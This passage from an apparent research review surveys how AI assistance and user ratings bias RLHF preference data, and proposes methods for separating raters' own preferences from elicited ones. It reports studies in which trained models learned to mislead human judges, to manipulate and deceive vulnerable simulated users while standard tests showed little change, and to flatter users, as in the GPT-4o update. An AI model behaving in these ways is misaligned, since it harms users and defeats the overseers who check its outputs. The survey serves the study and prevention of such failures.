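In the example above, the penalty is 0.10, exactly enough to keep the endorsement rate at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary trained policy without endorsing the false belief more often than the starting model did. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

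The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong. It also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting model had. It would be harder to use against an assistant that favours completeness, because some raters genuinely want more complete answers, whereas endorsing a false belief is always a mistake. A developer would have to know how much of the preference for completeness came from the assistant before choosing the size of the penalty.

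### When the trained model affects the judge

Two experiments from 2024 examined a different route, in which the model in training influences the people, or simulated people, who evaluate it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on earlier human evaluations of such answers and another trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. They then had 35 people judge answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

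| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task.

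In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the training and cast serious doubt on how ordinary it was. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories at all. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers.

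Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model after fixing these problems and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

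Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the story imitated real judges who have no time to check a long text. That is a fair description of some raters, but it means the experiment no longer shows that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information it needs. The human error rates are still evidence about these particular models. For assisted feedback, the dispute is another reason to give raters access to the evidence, as the quotations did in DeepMind's fact-checking experiments.

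Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of paid annotators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

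When all the simulated users could be influenced in this way, harmful or deceptive behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. When the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy-like setting, the model behaved badly with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and in the 2% case they were no different from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Using another AI to filter the data helped in some settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour.

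This differs from the averaging described earlier, where a reward model with no information about who had help learns one compromise for everyone. Here the conversation contained clues about the user, so the policy could learn separate behaviour for each group. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can only learn forms of influence that work on annotators in general. But annotators who chat with the model they are rating, as on Anthropic's early rating screen, may reveal enough about themselves for it to adapt to them.

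The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable ones would respond. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Carroll, who worked on both this study and the critique of Wen's study, considers the risk from user feedback different from the risk in ordinary annotation.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a model whose own outputs make up the preference dataset can skew that data so that RLHF strengthens an unwanted bias.

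### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The most direct test would be to train two matched reward models on the same pairs of outputs, one with labels from assisted raters and the other with labels from unassisted raters. No published study appears to have done this. Schroeder and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted labels but did not train reward models on them. Wu trained reward models on changed labels but did not use an assistant to change them.

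A few experiments come close to testing how AI assistance affects the preferences that reward models learn. In the driving-game studies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared reward functions learned from trained and untrained raters, but the trained raters received instruction rather than help from an AI assistant.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares a reward model trained on an AI's own labels with one trained on high-quality human labels. Chatbots trained with the two reward models did about equally well on average, but the one based on AI labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The experiment tests replacing human raters with AI, which may have quite different effects from assisting them.

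Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the experiment closest in design to a test of AI-assisted human feedback, but they used an AI as the judge. They trained a small Llama model with pairs of scoring instructions for the judge, one emphasising a value such as empathy or social harmony and the other playing it down. After 1,000 steps, training with the value emphasised produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with it played down. The researchers had selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values changed the rate of inappropriate agreement in both directions. Human raters might also respond differently from the AI judge if an assistant stressed the same value to them.

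A matched experiment would have to assign raters to the two groups at random and train several reward models on each set of labels, because training repeatedly on the same data produces different models. It would also have to test the models on unassisted labels, including labels for kinds of text the assistant had never discussed.

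## Evidence from working annotation and live products

Outsiders have little evidence about whether AI assistance has already shaped commercial reward models. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers can usually see an RLHF dataset's prompts, candidate replies and labels, and often timestamps. Rater IDs may be missing, and records of how long raters had been working or what they had read beforehand usually are. Researchers couldn't tell from such a dataset which labels came from raters who were using a chatbot.

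### What developers disclose about raters' tools

Two teams that built preference datasets in 2025 published opposite rules on annotators' use of AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI prepared 26 million preference pairs for a family of reward models. Annotators could consult search engines, leading chatbots, and models specialised in mathematics or code, but they could not hand the whole judgement to a language model and remained responsible for the final choice. Liu and colleagues still consider the process "human annotation".

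These annotators also had help before they opened any tool. For each pair of replies, a language model had written a description of what users would want in a good reply and a guideline for choosing between the two replies. Annotators checked and edited these notes, then used them to judge the replies. Such a guideline frames the comparison in advance. For example, a guideline that a good answer about ibuprofen covers doses and other painkillers would favour answer B before the rater had read either answer.

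Any bias in the human labels could also spread. Liu and colleagues gave those labels as examples to AI judges, which labelled further pairs, and also used them to pick the best reward model. That model then helped to filter tens of millions of pairs with no human involved. The largest reward models in the family did very well, and one with 8 billion parameters beat all other open models on seven benchmarks, so the assistance didn't ruin the data. But a benchmark score measures how often a model agrees with the benchmark's labels, not how often it agrees with what these annotators would have chosen without assistance.

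Researchers at the chip company Nvidia were stricter in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). They let annotators check facts but prohibited them from using LLM tools. Three to five people judged each item independently, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. This filter is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it would work badly if some annotators broke the rule. If a third of them secretly followed the same chatbot, then with five annotators per item, at least three would be following it on about one item in five. The filter would tend to keep their matching answers and discard the others. Nvidia's annotators may all have followed the rule, but their agreement does not prove that they did.

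Google DeepMind's documents show that the company is interested in assisted rating, but they don't establish how much of Gemini's training feedback comes from it. Shah and colleagues discuss AI critiques for raters at length, but describe their approach as a research agenda. Jain and colleagues recruited the raters for their fact-checking experiments from Prolific, a platform where researchers hire people for online studies.

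### Help that nobody offered

Crowd workers can use a chatbot even when the task doesn't provide one. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later study of a similar task on Prolific.

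To detect AI use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before chatbots were common and summaries from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used it to estimate that about a third of the summaries from 168 workers who had no instructions about AI were AI-written. They had also recorded copying and pasting, but the classifier was not given this data. It flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and only 9% of the rest, which is good evidence that it was detecting actual AI use.

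Three weeks later, the researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some got a direct request not to use AI, some got only a hint, and some faced an obstacle, such as an abstract displayed as an image.

| What workers faced | Estimated AI use | Workers who admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| No request or obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, text shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
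| Direct request, copy and paste disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

With no obstacle in place, the direct request lowered estimated use by less than four percentage points, which could be chance in groups of about 80, while admitted use fell by almost thirteen. The request may have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. Averaged over all the groups, the request lowered estimated use somewhat more, from about 24% to 19%. Self-reports look unreliable in any case. Only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the researchers' strictest checks, for impossibly fast work and for text pasted from ChatGPT's screen, admitted using AI.

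Similar behaviour among preference raters could reverse a close comparison. In the group that got only a request, 24% behaved this way. If the same share of preference raters let a chatbot that always picks B choose for them, support for the cautious ibuprofen answer would fall from 62% to 47%. If 16% did so, it would fall to 52%.

These rates can't be taken as estimates for preference labelling, though. Summarising a medical abstract in 100 words is slow work that a chatbot does in seconds, whereas choosing between two replies takes one click. Annotators are probably less tempted to use a chatbot for that choice, unless the replies are very long or the platform requires a written reason. Chatbot use is also much harder to detect in preference labelling, because a classifier can examine the text of a summary, but a click looks the same whether the annotator or a chatbot chose the reply.

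Unrequested AI help doesn't always make the work worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also more alike. Someone who needs good summaries might accept that similarity, but a developer who collects preferences is paying to learn how people differ.

These measurements date from July 2023, and more recent evidence is less direct. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers, not workers, and they depend on what the researchers could notice. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast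 work. Only five of the 44 had used detection software, and six had kept the suspect answers without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of their own 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Hearts from users

Users who rate a chatbot in a live product have usually been talking to it for some time. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on such ratings. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so about once in every 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight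 given to hearts during training, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the 28% rise in hearts also had the 16% drop in its helpfulness score, although the paper's introduction describes the rise as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Users therefore gave more hearts to a version that scored lower by the experts' standard, though the two groups were also answering different questions.

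The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training favored them. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

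Because Meta assigned users at random, the experiment shows that training on hearts caused the extra hearts, but not that users were better off. More than 99.8% of replies got no heart, and the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues defend hearts as a measure of satisfaction partly because users who give more of them are more likely to return the following week. But Cheng's experiments found that people also return to an AI that flatters them, so returning doesn't show whether the praise was good for them.

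### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more specific and more cautious. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been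 holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Several checks came before the release:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |
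| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

Only the expert testers raised doubts, and they worried mostly about tone. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well. The trial was a weak safeguard against flattery because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If flattery raises ratings in training, it will probably raise them in a trial too.

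Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let some users volunteer for earlier testing. In its first account, it had promised to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change is a reasonable response to ratings that people might later regret, but it would not help with a user whose view of the conversation had permanently changed.

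The episode does not prove that thumbs-up data makes models sycophantic, though it is often treated as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs data, or gives figures for how much more the trial users liked the update. The company was also explaining its own mistake. Its statements are good evidence about which checks it ran and why it went ahead with the update, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery.

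### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers compared users' ratings with the content of the conversations. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 by their potential to disempower the user. A conversation could do this by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

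The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more warmly than technical ones.

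Claude searched the transcripts for signs of actual harm, meaning that a user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up was well below average when the signs concerned actions or value judgements, but above average when users had come to hold false beliefs. Most of those with false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

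The study compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone from one rating to the next, so it doesn't show that people approve at first and regret it later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because a conversation in which the user complains about the advice is less likely to get a thumbs-up. Regret counted only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so someone who sent the message, lost the friend and never mentioned it to Claude would not appear. The researchers therefore regard their rates of actual harm, about 1 in 5,600 conversations for actions and 1 in 2,100 for beliefs, as lower bounds. The classifier could also overcount harm. It agreed with human labels to within one level more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

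Users also chose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic notes that people tend to rate unusually good or bad ones. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential grew over the year, especially from about June 2025, but the researchers could not say why. For example, users may have complained less about obvious mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

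A reward model does not necessarily learn the preferences that users appear to have. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times and used one of Anthropic's own reward models to select among the answers. Selecting from more answers changed the rate of disempowering ones little. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so other training data may have offset any influence from user approval. That would fit OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal. But the test prompts were artificial, and the reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers.

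### Liking an answer or being influenced by it

Perhaps users simply enjoy agreeable answers, and the chatbot has not changed their minds. This explains the Meta result well, because users can put a heart on a cheerful goodbye without having changed their opinions. It could also explain much of the GPT-4o episode, since a user may press thumbs-up on a compliment they know is excessive.

Anthropic's data also offers some support for this. Users usually asked for the verdicts they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and Anthropic concludes that they were not "being passively manipulated". The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected. Someone who arrives convinced that a colleague is plotting against them will probably give a thumbs-up to any reply that agrees, and the rating then reflects a view they already held. *Who's in Charge?* also raises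 the possibility that people have a lasting wish to defer to an AI, in which case they might still approve of its replies after reflection.

Other details are harder to explain by liking alone. In most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the beliefs became more elaborate or spread to new subjects as Claude confirmed them. Users might have been revealing a complete theory bit by bit, but some told Claude that it had opened their eyes. Some also ended relationships or prepared public announcements. The regret some users felt after sending Claude's messages also suggests that people can approve of a response at the time and judge it differently later. Cheng's experiments also found differences in what people believed, as well as in how they rated the AI.

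Both explanations are probably true of different users, with simple liking the more common. Even if simple liking explains all the ratings, a model trained on them will still become more agreeable, and policy training can magnify a small preference for agreement. A user who likes compliments and knows it is reporting their taste honestly, and the developer can decide how much weight to give that taste relative to accuracy. But a rating from a user whom the chatbot has persuaded is weaker evidence of taste, and it looks the same in the feedback log.

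## Methods for separating prior preferences from elicited ones

A log of final choices can't show which of them an assistant changed, no matter how long the log is. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple model of a biased user. The user repeatedly chooses between options that pay off with unknown probabilities, like slot machines, and misperceives some of the results. If the user mistakes 10% of wins for losses and 20% of losses for wins, a machine that pays half the time seems to pay 55% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machine really pays 55% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them.

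An observer who can intervene sometimes does better. In the same model, the observer forces a run of losses on one machine. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who explains away disappointing results, keeps playing. But the observer can't use this test to distinguish an unbiased user from one who misses some wins but sees every loss correctly, because both react to the losses in the same way. The intervention has to act on the bias in question. For assisted raters, that means removing the assistant, delaying its input or having it argue the other side.

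### Judging before and after

In the most familiar design, raters judge a pair of responses, read the assistant's comment and judge the pair again. A second group, chosen at random, judges twice without a comment. Suppose the share choosing response A rises from 40% to 62% in the assisted group and from 40% to 46% in the unassisted group. Judging the pair again accounts for 6 of the 22 points, so the assistant's effect is 16 points, or 0.65 in log-odds.

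The first judgements also show switches that cancel out in the totals. A rise from 40% to 62% could mean that 22 raters in every 100 switched to A and none switched away, or that 40 switched to A and 18 switched away. In the second case, the assistant may have persuaded some raters and annoyed others.

Asking first has a drawback, though, because raters remember their first answer and some will repeat it to seem consistent. The unassisted group corrects for drift that both groups share, but not for this, because only the assisted raters see a comment that could change their answer. Adding two groups that judge only once, one with the comment and one without, solves the problem. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design. If 70% of the new group with the comment choose A and 46% of the one without it do, the comment's effect on raters who haven't already answered is 24 points, and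 the earlier estimate was 8 points too low. Most annotators judge each pair once, so the larger figure is the relevant one for their labels.

A developer who needs only the average effect can skip the first judgements, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable. Precision then depends mostly on the number of raters. With 500 raters in each group, each judging one pair, the 95% interval around a 16-point difference runs from about 10 to 22 points, and with 100 it runs from about 2 to 30.

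### Judging before the advice

People's tendency to stick with their first answer can also be useful. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. An annotation platform could routinely have the rater pick A or B, then show the assistant's comment and let the rater confirm or change the choice. Storing both labels would give the developer a direct record of the prior preference for every item.

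Recording a rater's judgement before showing AI feedback works only if the rater takes that first judgement seriously. Raters who know that help is coming may skim both answers and pick either one. A rater who is reluctant to change a first judgement will also resist good advice as well as bad. For example, a rater who missed a warning about kidney problems in answer B might choose A, see the warning quoted in the feedback, and stay with A to avoid admitting the oversight. Asking for a first judgement may also create a preference in a rater who had none.

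When the two labels differ, the developer has to decide which to train on. A cautious option is to train on the pairs where the labels agree and send a sample of the others to new raters, who see the relevant facts but not the assistant's opinion. Discarding the disputed pairs after that would bias the training data, because they are often the close calls.

Another way to limit the assistant's influence is to let it ask questions but not give opinions. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, built such an assistant to replace discussions between annotators, which in an earlier study had taken some participants up to four hours for ten items. The assistant, a language model, used Socratic questioning to ask annotators to explain and defend their labels, which the annotators could then change. The researchers compared labels and confidence before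 and after the exchange.

They used two tasks from the earlier study. The first, identifying relations expressed in text, had correct answers, and annotators were right 64.79% of the time after talking with the model, compared with 48.86% after the human discussions. On the second, detecting sarcasm, they found no difference. Confidence rose for 28% of participants, but had not changed after the human discussions.

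The benchmark came from different people, in an experiment published in 2018, so the gap in accuracy may partly reflect who took part. Measuring the effect of the questions would require a comparison group that reconsidered its labels without being asked them. Besides asking questions, the model negotiated the boundaries between categories, restated annotators' earlier reasoning, and signalled when they had deliberated enough, so it could have approved some conclusions sooner than others.

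Even plain questions can change opinions. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one, an AI that prompted people to put supporting arguments into words significantly moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health. The comparison groups wrote reflectively, or used an AI that corrected their grammar or helped them regulate their emotions. The questions changed people's answers, as did the supposedly neutral thinking partner in Rahman's study, although the more moderate views may well be better ones. A developer should therefore test a questioning assistant like any other. Asking raters "What could go wrong for this user?" would probably favor answer A, and "What else might this user need to know?" would probably favor B.

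### Asking again later, and in other words

If an assistant's influence wears off, a later judgement should be closer to what the rater would have chosen alone. The developer shows raters the same pairs again after some days, without the assistant or their earlier choices. Hiding the earlier choices matters because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made. If the share choosing A falls from 62% to 50% after two weeks in the assisted group but stays at 46% in the unassisted group, the assistant's effect has shrunk from 16 points to 4.

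Whether the assistant's influence lasts is not a reliable test of whether the rater really changed their mind, because raters forget facts as well as slogans. A rater who chose B because of the kidney warning will go back to A after forgetting the warning, even though B was the better-informed choice. Lasting influence isn't always legitimate either, since a person may remember a misleading claim for years. Some raters will also have changed their answer for reasons unrelated to the assistant, as people did in the small retest of chatbot replies. The developer should therefore compare the two groups' totals rather than attribute each switch to the assistant.

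Repeated and reworded items help to find the pairs on which raters have little preference for an assistant to displace. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose audit introduced these diagnostics, would exclude or down-weight labels that vary wildly on content nobody has reason to care about. They would be cautious with labels that change with the wording, and use only stable labels as they are.

Developers have to plan these checks before collecting data, because few existing datasets contain the necessary repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey with slightly reworded prompts, in which about 13% of annotators scored equivalent content inconsistently.

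Critics object that these methods are too expensive for large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that repeating a small subset of items would already be informative, though they do not say how small it can be. The statistics support them. In a project with 100,000 labels, repeating 5% of the items adds 5,000 judgements. If the judgements are independent, that is enough to estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about 1.3 percentage points, but far too few to identify which individual labels are unreliable.

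The same technique can test the assistant directly. The developer keeps the facts in the assistant's comment fixed and changes only the wording, so that some raters read that B "covers more" and others read that A "leaves more out". If the two groups choose differently, the wording caused the difference.

### Randomising the assistant and recording its side

Instead of asking anybody twice, a developer can let chance decide for each comparison whether the assistant appears and which answer it supports. The platform stores this with the label as a number, z, which is 1 when the assistant backs A, −1 when it backs B, and 0 when it is absent. The reward model is then fitted with an extra term:

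P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + βz)

As before, β is the size of the assistant's push. The developer drops βz when using the model to score outputs, so that the policy trains on r alone.

A record of which response the assistant backed is essential. Suppose the raters' own margin for A over B is 1 in log-odds, so that 73% would choose A without help, and the assistant shifts that margin by 2 towards whichever response it backs. Then 95% choose A when the assistant backs A, and 27% do when it backs B. If the assistant backs each equally often and nobody records which one it backed, the reward model is trained on an average of 61% and learns a margin of about 0.45. It still ranks A above B, but the margin has shrunk by more than half because support for A, which was already high, rises by only 22 points when the assistant backs A and falls by 46 when it backs B.

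Multiplying all the margins by a constant would not undo the shrinkage, because margins shrink by different proportions. With the same pushes, if the raters' own margin is 3, it shrinks to 1.83, and if it is 0.2, it shrinks to 0.08. If the data records which response the assistant backed, the raters' own margin and the push are easy to calculate. The log-odds of choosing A are 3 when the assistant backs A and −1 when it backs B, so the raters' own margin is half the sum, or 1, and the push is half the difference, or 2.

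That calculation assumes that the assistant is equally persuasive on both sides. If it adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing A when it backs A but subtracts 3 when it backs B, the log-odds are 2 and −2, and their average is 0. The developer would conclude that raters are indifferent, although 73% of them prefer A. Some comparisons should therefore have no assistant.

An assistant may also change how carefully people read. A single push term would not represent an assistant that led raters to skim, but unassisted comparisons help with this subtler problem too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the probabilities of raters' choices can't separate what they value from how attentive they are or from a habit of picking a default. If attention varies between comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit may even reverse the true ranking. The paper calls for experiments on how AI assistance affects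 the information in people's comparisons.

A version of the separate term already exists for biased annotators. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for training a policy on labels without a reward model. It gives each annotator a number for their bias towards some declared attribute, such as length. When two answers differ in that attribute, the method uses the number to predict the annotator's vote but leaves it out of the policy. A vote that matches the annotator's bias then affects the policy less, and a vote against it affects the policy more. If the policy starts out indifferent and the bias is 1, a vote against the bias has about 2.7 times the influence of a vote with it.

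To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to AI responses, using first names that signal a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured some of them. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured signatures from 0.5 to 0.96, and the modified method removed 81–95% of that shift. They also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, on which DPO makes answers longer. The method removed about half of the lengthening, with no loss in judged quality. The first result is easier to interpret because the researchers knew how much bias they had introduced, whereas some MultiPref annotators may have had good reasons to prefer the longer answers.

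Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't resolve that doubt. A developer can infer from votes how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased they all are. Adding 0.5 to everyone's bias towards long answers, while subtracting 0.5 from the reward for length, leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The developer therefore has to fix the shared level by some other means. By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can set a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

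An assistant that always favours completeness creates the same ambiguity, since the raters might already like complete answers. Randomising which answer it argues for removes the ambiguity, because the comment then varies while the two answers stay the same. However, the assistant will then sometimes argue for the worse answer. A developer can reduce the harm by restricting it to true remarks, such as "A is more careful" and "B is more complete", and by running the experiment on only a fraction of the comparisons. Declaring every attribute that the assistant might favour also helps. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two planted biases, the method removed only part of that bias, and the other stayed in the policy.

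### Choices that survive both frames

Economists can use the same randomised data without assuming a logistic formula. Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 inferring people's preferences only from choices they make consistently across frames. But most people face a decision under only one frame, so analysts can't see who would have chosen consistently. Goldin and Reck showed how to recover the preferences of consistent choosers as a group in their 2018 working paper *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

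Suppose that 70% of raters choose A when the assistant favours A, and 45% of a comparable group choose A when the assistant favours B. If the advice never turns a rater against the option it favours, the 45% who chose A against the advice would have chosen A either way, and the 30% of the first group who chose B against the advice would have chosen B either way. The remaining 25% choose whichever option the assistant favours.

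| Type of rater | Share |
|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 45% |
| Always chooses B | 30% |
| Follows the assistant | 25% |

Among the 75% of raters who are consistent, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. The followers' own preferences are unknown, so A's true share among all raters is between 45% (if every follower prefers B) and 70% (if every follower prefers A).

The result depends on four assumptions. First, which answer the assistant favours must not change how good the answers are for the rater. Second, raters must be randomly assigned to see the assistant favour A or B. Third, a rater who would choose the same answer in both cases must really prefer it. Fourth, no rater may choose B when the assistant favours A and A when it favours B.

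The last assumption is doubtful because Wise's political chatbots drove some people in the opposite direction. If 10% of raters always defy the assistant, then only 35% always choose A and 20% always choose B, and A leads by 64 to 36 among the consistent raters. The method understates this lead because it wrongly counts half of the defiers as loyal to A and half as loyal to B. Goldin and Reck prove that this error always pulls the estimate towards an even split, so the consistent raters still favour A by at least 60 to 40. But without the assumption, the limits on the share of the whole group that prefers A widen to an almost useless 15% to 100%. Most raters could then even choose A under both frames while most of them prefer B.

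The method removes only the effect of the frame that the developer varied, so a consistent mistake can still count as a preference. For example, raters who are always impressed by six confident paragraphs will choose B whatever the assistant recommends, and the method counts this as a preference for B.

One view is that followers have no relevant preference, so the answer is 60 to 40 and no further analysis is needed. This fits the idea that people construct some preferences while answering. But followers may have real preferences that they haven't worked out or don't think worth defending, and these could differ from everyone else's. Goldin and Reck found such a difference in data on workplace pensions, where employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

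They suggest two ways to learn about the followers. One is to group people by characteristics such as experience or education, and assume that the followers in each group have similar preferences to its consistent members. The other is to vary something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily people are swayed but not what they prefer. Suppose the figures above come from hurried raters, and that with more time, 65% choose A when the assistant favours it and 50% when it doesn't. Then 50% always choose A, 35% always choose B, and 15% follow the assistant. The extra time has made another 10% of raters consistent, and they divide equally between A and B. If the remaining followers divide equally too, A's overall share is 57.5%.

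A developer who pooled the two hurried groups would also get 57.5%, but only by coincidence. Pooling generally pulls the result towards one half, which Goldin and Reck illustrate with a referendum that needs a large majority. If officials print two versions of the question in equal numbers, the voters who follow the wording split evenly, and the measure may fail even though most of the consistent voters strongly support it.

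The reward model's margin is 0.41 if the developer counts only the consistent raters, 0.30 after pooling, and 0.32 with the separate βz term. These differences are small for this pair but would grow with the number of followers. The economists' method works on group totals, so it needs many raters for each pair or kind of pair, whereas the developer can estimate the separate term from the whole dataset. The advantage of the economists' method over the before-and-after design is that nobody has to judge twice. Goldin and Reck note that showing people both frames may itself affect their choices, depending on which they see first.

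### Correcting labels after the fact

Many developers already have their labels and no record of who had help. They can try to identify the suspect ones and give them less weight. Luo and colleagues, whose method came up earlier, attach a weight w between 0 and 1 to every label. The probability that the model assigns to the label is:

w × (probability of the label) + (1 − w) × (probability of the opposite label)

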